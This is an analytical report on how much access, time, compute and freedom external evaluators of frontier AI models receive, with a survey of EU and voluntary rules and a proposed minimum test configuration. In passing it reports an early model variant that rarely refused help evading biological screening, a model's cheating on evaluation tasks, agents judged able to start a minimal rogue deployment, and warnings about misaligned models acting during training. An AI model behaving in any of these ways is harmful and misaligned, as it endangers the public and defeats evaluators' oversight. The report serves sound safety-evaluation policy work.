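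The evaluators with the most access faced the most restrictions on what they could publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

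This arrangement is better than saying nothing, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. But they can't assess the evidence themselves, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator might have read the same documents differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can check.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, had a week with the versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra closest to launch. It tested the model for abilities that could help someone misuse biology. It had access from 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

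SecureBio received several variants of the same model, which let it examine the layers of safeguards one at a time. One variant had all the production safeguards. Another lacked the separate classifiers that screen requests for biological dangers, and a third, "railfree", also lacked the model's own training to refuse. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although the corresponding variants of earlier models had usually refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time.

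The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. If SecureBio had tested only the public version, it would have found nothing wrong, and the model would have gone on sale with one of its two layers of protection barely working. SecureBio found mixed changes in capability from earlier models and no clear jump.

AISI tested the same model's hacking abilities with its cyber safeguards off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces a new range, or practice network, called Zero Energy. AISI designed it like a real company network, put the design through a security review, and planted no route in. Builders of practice networks normally plant weaknesses for the attacker to find, so an agent that succeeds may only have found what someone left there. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range, its hardest to date. It notes that the results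 don't apply to the public versions of the models, which have their safeguards on.

METR's list contains no report on Google's Gemini models, although Google gave METR access to internal models for the Frontier Risk Report. METR can also test any model once it is on sale. Kinniment and colleagues used only public models for METR's November 2026 update. Developers cannot end the access window for such a test or edit its results, but the test comes too late to influence the release.

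### Which conclusions could have changed

| Test | Access | Published conclusion | Main limit | Likely effect of a larger configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o1-preview, Sept 2024 | About a week | No better than the best public model; no upper bound | Developer: time | Probably a higher rank |
| METR, o1, Dec 2024 | About 10 days; earlier checkpoint; no reasoning | Results for a baseline and an improved agent | Developer: time and version | Probably a higher score |
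| METR, o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Short | About 1.8 and 1.5 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon | Developer: time | Higher scores, as METR expected |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | Two weeks; final version confirmed late | Horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes; low risk | Developer: changing versions | A longer horizon; probably still low risk |
| METR, four companies, Feb–March 2026 | A month; internal models with reasoning | Agents plausibly able to start a minimal rogue deployment | Developers: control over what METR published | None on ability, except to strengthen it |
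| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and railfree versions; raw reasoning | No robust horizon; no full automation of AI research | Task set | Small without longer, cheat-resistant tasks |
| METR, Opus 5.5, Sept 2026 | 10 business days | Consistent with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling | Developer and evaluator: time and five tasks | Uncertain |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 2026 | 18 days to the final report; several variants | No clear jump in ability; one weak safeguard | Developer: time | A smaller one would have missed the weak safeguard |
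| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra, Dec 2026 | Cyber safeguards off | Solved AISI's hardest range | None for a success | None |

The conclusion about o1-preview was the least secure. Its rank among public models had risen sharply in four days, and a few more days might well have put it first. METR's refusal to state an upper bound would still have been justified. That is a good reason to publish such refusals prominently, because a reader who remembered only that o1-preview was no better than existing models would have been misled.

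METR's low-risk verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had more room for error, because its worst-case forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes was well under its 20-hour bound. If the forecast rises in proportion to the measured horizon, a scaffold that lengthened the horizon by half, to about 4 hours, would have raised the forecast to about 20 hours. METR's most generous recalculation of the horizon, 5 hours 15 minutes, would have raised the forecast past the bound.

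The verdict may still have been right. METR also argued that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, and a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. But the worst-case forecast was not very cautious, because another company's model almost reached it within months, at about the forecast date. In early 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, on an enlarged suite and with a very wide margin of error. This doesn't refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models.

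Irregular's finding that the same model couldn't solve hard challenges is easier to doubt. Its later study with AISI found that models of that generation solved more cyber tasks when they had larger token budgets. A larger budget could have overturned the earlier finding, and with so few hard challenges, one or two successes late in a run would have been enough.

Token budgets and scaffolds limit evaluators less often in tests from mid-2026 onward. METR could have doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's budget and still not known how to score the model's cheating. For Opus 5.5, more time and more tasks might have changed METR's view of what the model could add to Anthropic's research. But more API access would not have shown whether AI had already sped up that research, because answering that requires Anthropic's internal records.

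## What codes, standards and guidance ask for

METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, under private arrangements with the developers. Since 2024, governments, industry groups and evaluators have published texts on what outside testers need. The European Union's texts are backed by law, while the others discussed below are voluntary.

### The EU Code of Practice

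The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to do this and names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

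The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, which is binding. A developer may sign the Code or show compliance by other appropriate methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under Appendix 3, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it during testing. Examples include adapting test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works), rate limits, scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, elicitation has to match what people who might misuse the model could manage. It also has to match the model's expected use, for example with a scaffold or tools equivalent to those in the developer's planned products.

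An evaluator could use the condition about misuse to argue for more tokens. Suppose a developer offers 5 million tokens per run for a hacking test and the evaluator wants 50 million. AISI's runs at the larger budget cost about $10 on average, which most attackers can afford, so the smaller cap doesn't match what attackers could do. The developer might reply that the Code also calls for assessment proportionate to the risk, and that its own risk scenario concerns attackers with little money or skill. Signatories write the risk scenarios themselves, so they have considerable influence over which attackers a test has to match.

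When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to add a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, so a low cap should still lead to a larger margin. However, the Code contains no formula for the margin, and a developer could add only a nominal one.

Appendix 3.4 lists what the people testing a model should receive.

| Resource | What signatories commit to provide |
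|---|---|
| Model access | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, the model's reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate |
| Time | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the tests; for example, at least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
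| Compute | Adequate budgets, allowing for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and re-runs |
| Staff | Adequate staffing; for an external team, the developer may rely on the team's own assurance |
| Engineering | Adequate budgets and support, including to find bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially |

Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators, who can expect adequate resources but not necessarily the same resources as the developer's own staff. For example, a developer could give its internal team a billion tokens per run and an external team 10 million without departing from the Code, as long as 10 million was adequate.

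The compute and engineering terms address problems that have lowered scores in real evaluations, such as small token budgets, tight rate limits, server errors and unnoticed bugs. But the Code gives no numbers for "adequate" or "sufficiently long", so developers can see which resources to consider but not how much to supply.

The exception is time. Few published tests of unreleased models have lasted 20 business days. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for about nine business days before it sent OpenAI a draft, and SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for about 15 before its final report. METR's exercise with four companies in early 2026 did last about 20.

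The shorter tests aren't proof that anyone broke the Code, since the 20 days are only an example. The 20 days also cover the whole job, and an evaluator that reuses an existing suite may need less time because it can do much of the design before it gets the model. A developer might also try to count days that the evaluator spent on an early checkpoint, because Appendix 3 has no rule on how close the tested version must be to the released one. That reading would have helped the developer in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max case.

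The Code is firmer on privacy, and bars signatories from storing or analysing an external evaluator's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Under these terms, an evaluator should not have to choose between seeing a model's reasoning and keeping its own tasks private, as METR probably did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

#### When a developer can skip outside testing

Signatories may go without external evaluators if they searched early for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

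The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed or put on the market before the Code. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant light-weight benchmarks. This comparison can miss differences between models when the token budget is small. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so two models could tie at 1 million tokens and differ substantially at 50 million. The Code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to run the benchmarks under its general rules for evaluations, which include the elicitation terms. A developer that takes "light-weight" to mean low-compute could still miss the difference.

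#### Testing after release, and reporting

Signatories also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators adequate free access after release, unless the similar-model exemption applies. This includes access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Kinniment and colleagues used only public models, so this access would have helped them if they had wanted to test without filters. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

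The developer must tell the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what access and resources it gave its internal and external testers. It can instead have the external evaluators send their information directly. The AI Office also receives a description of how the developer elicited the model's abilities and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

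Five samples are too few to catch most faults in the setup. If a rate limit spoiled 10% of the runs, a random set of five transcripts would include no spoiled run about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and might do so after reading the report on resources. A regulator who reads that an evaluator had three days and 2 million tokens per run has a reason to distrust a low score, even if all five transcripts look normal.

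#### How well developers follow it

*Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' reports about their models against Appendix 3.2. It found flexible token limits in at least one developer's cyber tests, and weapons-related tests scored on the best of five attempts. These findings rely on the developers' descriptions of their own internal tests, so they don't show what outside evaluators received.

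Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. This is a little harsh, because Appendix 3.4 names the forms of access, including access to a model's internal activations. But the words "as appropriate" let the developer choose among them, unless the AI Office disagrees. Charnock and colleagues propose a set of access levels matched to the Code, so that an evaluator could request a level by name instead of negotiating each item.

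### What the Commission can demand for its own tests

The European Commission can test models itself, independently of the Code. According to its *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and a developer that refuses access faces fines.

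The Act names only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" as means of access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which is binding, requires the Commission to specify the means, conditions and time limit whenever it requests access. The Commission may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much text the model can process in a given time).

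A term like this would matter most for throughput. An evaluator working under a private contract can only request a minimum rate, but the Commission could write one into its decision. For example, to finish 1,000 runs of 32 million tokens each in a day, it could require at least about 22 million tokens a minute.

The Commission may also request access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to everything the developer's own employees can use. It can have the developer switch off logging of the tests where confidentiality requires this. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A rate limit that gave an agent too few tokens to finish its task in time would be such a constraint.

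The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the draft of this regulation, arguing that tests through an API alone miss some systemic risks and that a detailed list would make long legal battles over access less likely. The final text keeps the items the institute singled out. For testing what an agent can do, though, throughput and an unfiltered version of the model probably matter more than its weights, unless the evaluator wants to fine-tune it.

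Evaluators whom a developer invites do not get these powers. METR or SecureBio could use them only if the Commission appointed them, and their past work might count against them. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared resources and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR's use of free tokens and its pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon don't disqualify it, but the rule makes the most experienced evaluators harder to appoint.

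#### The state of enforcement

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The implementing regulation followed on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

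On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers evaluation. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

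Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. He was answering a question about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. So far, the public steps have been requests and warnings. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so the AI Office will probably rely on developers' reports for most models and run its own tests only in cases that worry it.

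### Government guidance without legal force

In the United States, CAISI has drafted NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft for voluntary adoption, with comments open until 31 March 2026. It seems not to be final yet, since the guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 still cites the initial draft.

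The Network's guidance builds on NIST's draft and is written for third-party evaluators. It has no legal force. The Network advises evaluators to report the reasoning effort they set, record which company hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on, keep full logs, and try a small run before paying for a large one. The guidance does not cover what developers should provide to evaluators.

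The guidance leaves the main questions about resources open. The Network advises evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost, but calls it an open research question whether a version of a test that uses less compute counts as good practice. It also doesn't settle which items an evaluator with little money should run first. In an earlier consensus text, published by UK AISI, the Network raised the same question about priorities, including in elicitation. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, has since offered a partial answer. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA advises evaluators short of time, compute, access or expertise to begin by working out which decision the test will inform.

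INESIA's advice helps more with choosing tests than with choosing a budget. Suppose the decision is whether to release a model without cyber safeguards, and an evaluator can run either 100 tasks at 5 million tokens each or ten at 50 million. If the worry is a sustained attack, the advice favours the ten long runs, because all 100 short runs could fail for lack of tokens. But the evaluator would see this problem only if they already suspected that the model does better with a larger budget.

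The Network's guidance does not cover agent tests. For scaffolds, sandboxes and agents' reliability, the Network refers readers to four other texts: NIST's draft on benchmarks, METR's example protocol, and two research papers, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser and colleagues and a paper on building benchmarks by Zhu, Jin and colleagues. Evaluators who follow these references to find out how much an agent should be allowed to use have only those four texts to work from, and the METR protocol was written for much weaker models. It dates from March 2024, six months before o1-preview and well before anyone ran tests at 50 million tokens.

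The guidance does cover one part of the agent's configuration, internet access. One of its remedies for cheating is to switch off that access where it is not essential. Deciding when it is essential is difficult, as AISI's and Anthropic's incidents later in the summer showed.

### Voluntary texts from evaluators and developers

#### METR's guidelines and protocol

METR's 2024 documents are more specific about agents than the Network's guidance. Its elicitation guidelines are meant to help evaluators measure what a model could do with moderate elicitation effort, without having to do all of that work first. The guidelines are voluntary, but a developer could adopt them in its safety policy or write them into a contract.

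Their most useful rule on resources is that evaluators repeat spurious failures or count them as successes. A bad setup therefore weakens the developer's safety claim. If a developer supplied too little throughput, stalled runs that weren't repeated would count as successes, making the model look more dangerous. Under ordinary scoring, the same stalls would make it look safer.

However, the rule covers only limits that the evaluator set by mistake. If the developer deliberately caps each run at 2 million tokens and the evaluator accepts this, the resulting failures are harder to call spurious.

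In the accompanying example protocol, METR (2024) aimed for an exercise that a small team could finish in around a month with a few million dollars, which is cheap beside the cost of training a leading model. METR also wanted the protocol to be specific enough to commit to in advance, with a result that an external evaluator could check. A month is close to the Code's 20 business days. The budget is still generous by current standards, at several times the cost of even a very expensive MirrorCode evaluation. The time target is harder to meet, since METR has rarely had a month with an unreleased model.

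#### The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1

Evaluators have also written a voluntary standard for the conditions of their own work, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, by Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues at the AI Evaluator Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1, updated on 4 December 2025.

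*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough compute for iterative and exploratory testing, enough time for a thorough assessment, and the analytic autonomy to decide the test's scope and methods and how to present the results.

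The qualification "iterative and exploratory" matters because elicitation can take more runs than the main batch. For example, testing ten versions of a scaffold on 20 development tasks, six times each, takes 1,200 runs before the main batch begins, and METR's main batch has about 1,000. If a developer bases the token allowance on the main batch alone, the evaluator will have to choose between a tuned agent and a full set of results.

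Autonomy over methods would presumably let evaluators bring their own scaffolds, so AEF-1 comes closest of these texts to granting that right. Autonomy over presentation is harder to reconcile with current practice, given the control OpenAI and Anthropic had over what METR published in 2026.

AEF-1 covers whether a particular evaluation met certain conditions. Adan and colleagues think it should also cover whether the evaluator could repeat the evaluation without depending on those who supply the resources. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the Network's members, and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. In the 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record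 of Kenya running the models.

The sample is small and depends on the researchers' own coding of public documents. Still, their rules usefully distinguish philanthropic grants, which count as giving the evaluator control of its resources, from a provider's credits, which count as giving only partial control. By that standard, METR's free tokens leave it partly dependent even when they are plentiful. The Code has a similar weakness, since a signatory supplies adequate compute for one model and the evaluator has to obtain it again for the next.

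#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, takes a looser view. It outlines practices among its members in which internal teams carry out the main assessments and third parties complement them where appropriate. Third parties can confirm a developer's findings, add an independent method, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when the assessment takes place and how deep it goes.

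Some of this flexibility can be justified. An expert who reviews a developer's biology results needs documents and conversations more than tokens, so a fixed compute budget would be pointless. Giving outsiders unfiltered access to an unreleased model also creates a security risk. But flexibility helps least when the developer has an interest in a quick, shallow test. A company that has signed the Code cannot rely on the Forum's flexibility in the EU, where external evaluation is the default and skipping it requires an exemption.

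### Proposals to put the terms in writing

Other proposals focus on the contract between evaluator and developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a written agreement that covers access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to cut access once a review has begun, or to stop an evaluator from following up a worrying result. But neither side can foresee everything the evaluator will need, such as the days METR spent on scaffold work for o1-preview.

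Security terms can also conflict with agent tests. The same proposal mentions session limits, company-managed devices and activity logs as possible controls. A session limit of a few hours is sensible for a person reading confidential files, but the same limit on API access would cut off a 14-hour run. The contract would therefore need separate terms for the evaluator's staff and its agents.

*Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) comes from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and was supported by Google. It compares kinds of access with the security risks they bring and calls for harmonised access tiers. Like the levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, tiers would give developers and evaluators a shared vocabulary. They would be most useful for settling what an evaluator may see, but an evaluator with the highest tier of access to a model's internals could still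 have too few tokens to finish a long run.

### What the texts leave open

| Text | Force | Who has to act | Tools and scaffold | Compute and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Voluntary route to complying with binding law | Developer | At least match likely misusers and planned products | Adequate compute for long, parallel and repeated runs; 20 business days as an example |
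| European Commission: Regulation 2026/1755 | Binding, for the Commission's own tests | Developer, on request | Up to whatever the developer's employees have | The Commission may set throughput and latency, and sets the deadline for access |
| NIST: AI 800-2 | Voluntary; draft | Evaluator | Advice on benchmark protocols | Cost control is one consideration |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: July 2026 guidance | Voluntary; agent tests out of scope | Evaluator | Document and justify settings; no internet where not essential | Weigh thoroughness against cost |
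| AI Evaluator Forum: AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarise it | Voluntary | Both | Evaluator controls the methods | Enough compute for exploratory testing; enough time to be thorough |
| Frontier Model Forum: 2025 report | Voluntary | Developer | Left to the developer | Timing and depth left to the developer |
| METR: elicitation guidelines | Voluntary | Evaluator | Reasoning, command line, long tasks | Runs that a mistaken limit stopped don't count as failures |
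| METR: example protocol | Voluntary | Evaluator | An example for others to adapt | A small team, a few million dollars, around a month |

The EU's texts place duties on developers, while most of the detailed advice about agents is for evaluators. Even if an evaluator follows METR's guidelines closely, the developer's allowance can run out before the evaluation is finished. An evaluator's weak scaffold can also lead to a poor measurement when the developer has supplied everything in the Code's list.

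None of the texts in the table specifies a number of tokens per run. An "adequate" budget could be 2 million tokens or 10 billion, depending on the task, and the amount will change with each generation of models. A figure set in early 2025, when METR's cap was 2 million, would now be badly out of date. The minimum may not need to be a number, but without either a number or a rule, two honest parties have no way to resolve a disagreement about what is adequate.

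None of them sets a rate limit either. The Code mentions adapting rate limits, and the Commission can require a certain throughput for its own tests. In a survey reported in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Chinese developer Z.ai said it placed no limits on the rate or volume of external evaluators' queries. Its evaluator was a state-affiliated Chinese academy testing general safety issues, and such testing may need far fewer tokens than a suite of long agent tasks.

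An evaluator's right to use its own scaffold has to be inferred. It follows fairly naturally from evaluators' autonomy over methods under AEF-1, and less directly from the Code's call for state-of-the-art elicitation. A developer could meet the Code's condition about expected use by offering only its own product as a scaffold. The evaluator would then have to show that a better scaffold exists, which would be hard to do without first running one.

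There is also no quick, independent way to settle disputes over whether an evaluator's allowance is adequate. The AI Office can judge a developer's report after the fact, and an evaluator might be able to use the new complaint tool. But an evaluator who discovers on day eight that the allowance is too small needs an answer by the next day, and only someone who works for the developer can give it.

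## Designing a minimum configuration

An evaluator and a developer could settle such a dispute much faster if they had agreed on what counts as enough before the evaluator received the model. Published standards and evaluators' practice suggest four definitions: a fixed floor, a rule for finding a sufficient budget, parity with the developer's own staff, and parity with a well-funded attacker.

### Four definitions of "enough"

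A fixed floor is a set minimum, such as 50 million tokens per run. Its main advantage is that anyone with the logs can check whether the evaluator received it. Both sides can also put the number in a contract months ahead, and the developer can reserve the computing power. But a fixed floor goes out of date quickly, as METR's cap of 2 million tokens did. An expiry date would help, as would a floor that rises with task length, since AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens.

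Under a sufficiency rule, the evaluator raises the budget until the results stop improving. AISI's "minimum informative budget" applies such a rule to a model's reach, meaning the tasks the model can solve at all. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two of five attempts solve it, which rules out a single lucky run. The evaluator measures each new model afresh, so there is no need to guess about future models, and few tokens are wasted on a model that has stopped gaining. The rule's worst problem is that performance can stay flat over a wide range of budgets and then rise. On AISI's range The Last Ones, which took at least 30 million tokens to finish, an evaluator who counted only complete solutions and doubled the budget from 2 million to 4 million tokens would have seen no gain and stopped. Scoring partial progress, as AISI does with that range's 32 steps, makes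 this mistake less likely, but many tasks have no such milestones.

Parity with the developer means that outsiders get whatever the company's own staff get. Nobody has to pick a number, and the allowance grows with the company's own practice. Parity also suits dangers that arise inside the company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. The budgets the company gives its own agents are the ones that matter for that danger. The weakness is that the developer sets the standard. If its safety team tests with 2 million tokens per run, parity entitles outsiders to only 2 million, even if the company's engineers let the same model work for days. The rule would have to use the most generous budget anywhere in the company, which outsiders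 can't see. In the EU, the AI Office could at least compare what internal and external testers received, because signatories of the Code report both.

Parity with a misuser is the closest of the four to the actual risk. AISI found on its cyber ranges that an attacker needs money but no special skill to benefit from a larger budget. The attacker can also spread that money over many runs, which a cap per run doesn't reflect. At $0.80 per million tokens, $10,000 buys 250 runs of 50 million tokens. If each run has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the 250 will succeed about 92% of the time, whereas an evaluator who makes five runs will see a success only about 5% of the time. For this reason, OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost per success as well as the success rate in reports.

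However, nobody knows the attacker's budget. A petty criminal and a foreign intelligence service can spend very different amounts, so whoever writes the threat scenario largely decides how many tokens the test gets. OpenAI also warns that testers who assume too large a budget may overstate how likely or severe an attack is. The definition also doesn't help testers set a budget for loss of control, where there may be no attacker.

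A workable minimum would probably combine the four. The evaluator starts at a floor that expires after six months, then doubles the budget until the gain is small or a run costs more than the attacker in the agreed scenario could pay. If the company's own staff routinely use more than that, the evaluator raises the budget to their level. If the score is still rising at the end, the evaluator reports it as a lower bound.

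### A stopping rule with numbers

Suppose an evaluator has 71 tasks, the size of AISI's capture-the-flag suite, and runs each five times, for 355 runs. The evaluator chooses to stop testing when doubling the budget raises the success rate by less than 2 percentage points. The figures below are invented.

| Token budget | Runs solved, of 355 | Success rate | Gain from doubling, in points | Standard error of the gain |
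|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 71 | 20.0% | – | – |
| 10M | 92 | 25.9% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 20M | 107 | 30.1% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 40M | 115 | 32.4% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 80M | 119 | 33.5% | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The evaluator stops at 80 million tokens because the last doubling added only 1.1 points. Whether that is sound depends on the sampling error.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* runs, with *k* runs of each task, it is

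$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. If the runs were independent, *ρ* would be 0, and the standard error at a 30% success rate would be about 2.4 points. But an agent that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again, so five runs of one task tell the evaluator less than single runs of five tasks.

GPT-5's uneven record on tasks near its time horizon suggests the size of this effect. It had mixed results on a third of those tasks. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run of these, *ρ* would be about two-thirds, and a suite with that pattern would have a standard error of about 4.7 points. At a correlation of 1, the extra runs would add nothing and the standard error would be 5.4 points. Real agents are noticeably less consistent than that. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards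 a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. UK AISI allows for the correlation by resampling both tasks and runs when it calculates the error bands around its cyber horizons.

If the evaluator had made a separate set of runs for each budget, an error of 3 or 4 points would hide the gains in the table. Even with independent runs, the difference between 30.1% and 32.4% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the larger budget could easily score worse by chance.

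Using one set of 80-million-token runs to measure success at every budget avoids most of this noise. A run that succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a success at every budget in the table, so it adds no noise to comparisons between budgets. The gain from 20 million to 40 million then depends only on the eight runs that first succeeded between those two points, and its standard error is about 0.8. Separate sets for each budget would need about 19 times as many runs to be as precise. If all eight successes came from the same two tasks, though, the evidence for a gain would rest on those tasks alone.

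This method probably understates scores at small budgets and so exaggerates the gains from larger ones. This leads the evaluator to stop too late, which is the safer mistake when the question is whether a model is dangerous.

Even with the sharper comparison, the decision to stop at 80 million tokens is uncertain, because there were only four late successes and the true gain could be as high as 2.6 points at the 95% confidence level. A cautious evaluator would stop only if that upper limit were below the threshold, which with 355 runs means no more than two late successes. To show with 95% confidence that a gain is below McFadyen and colleagues' threshold of about 0.3 points, an evaluator would need about 1,000 runs with no late successes.

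The threshold should depend on the decision the test will inform. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards if the success rate reaches 40%. A rate of 33.5% that rose steadily by 2 points per doubling of the token budget would reach 40% at about 760 million tokens, or roughly $600 per run. If the attackers in the threat scenario could pay that much, a threshold of 2 points is too loose.

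Evaluators can also roughly estimate the maximum gain from a larger token budget without using more tokens, since a larger budget helps only the runs that the cap stopped. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a joint test in which one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in 19% of its failed Cybench tasks. If such a model succeeded 30% of the time, more tokens could add at most about 13 percentage points to its success rate, unless it worked differently when it knew it had more.

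### An illustrative configuration

The table below draws on published texts and measurements. No organisation has adopted it, and its numbers are examples of terms that two parties could agree on.

| Item | Illustrative minimum | Check an outsider could perform |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shell, Python, file editing, files that persist between steps, package installation, a way to submit; GPUs and specialist programs where tasks need them | Run a known correct solution to each task in the same sandbox |
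| Network | Local mirror by default; live access only if evaluator and developer both approve it in writing | Try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and compare the traffic log with the approval |
| Scaffold freedom | Evaluator may use and change any scaffold; developer offers its own and names the settings it knows to help | Ask a second team to beat the reported score on the development tasks |
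| Token budget | Start at 5M per run and double until the upper limit on the gain is below 2 points, or until the agreed attacker could not pay | Recompute the curve from each run's token count at first success |
| Running time | No time limit that ends a run before its tokens do; clock pauses while the scaffold waits for the server | Count the runs that a time limit ended |
| Throughput | Enough to finish the whole batch in five days, reserved for this evaluator | Send requests at the promised rate for an hour on the first day |
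| Access window | 20 business days, counted from the day the agreed rate works | Compare dated access logs with the published timeline |
| Changed checkpoint | At least one new run per task, all runs again if the score moves noticeably, and a longer window to match | Match the version in the logs with the released version, and rerun a sample after release |
| Disclosure | Full curve, every limit, model version, scaffold, excluded runs and redactions | Reproduce the headline figure from the published data |

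The token floor can be as low as 5 million because it is only the starting point for doubling. A higher floor would save little, since the evaluator gets the results for smaller budgets from the same runs.

Throughput would be the hardest item for developers to promise and the one evaluators would miss most. At 80 million tokens each, 355 runs could use up to 28.4 billion tokens, and finishing them in five days would take about 4 million tokens a minute. According to Axios, researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly hit its limits. A promised rate would not help much if three other organisations were using it at the same time.

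Running each task once on a changed checkpoint is a weak test. With 71 independent runs on the new version and 355 on the old, a difference would have to reach about 12 points before the evaluator could tell it from chance. Repeating all 355 runs lowers this threshold to about 7 points. Using the same tasks both times probably lowers both thresholds somewhat, but a modest change would still go undetected. A longer evaluation window adds to the risk, since Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release. They also want evaluators to keep access to the tested version after newer ones replace it, because otherwise nobody else can repeat the test.

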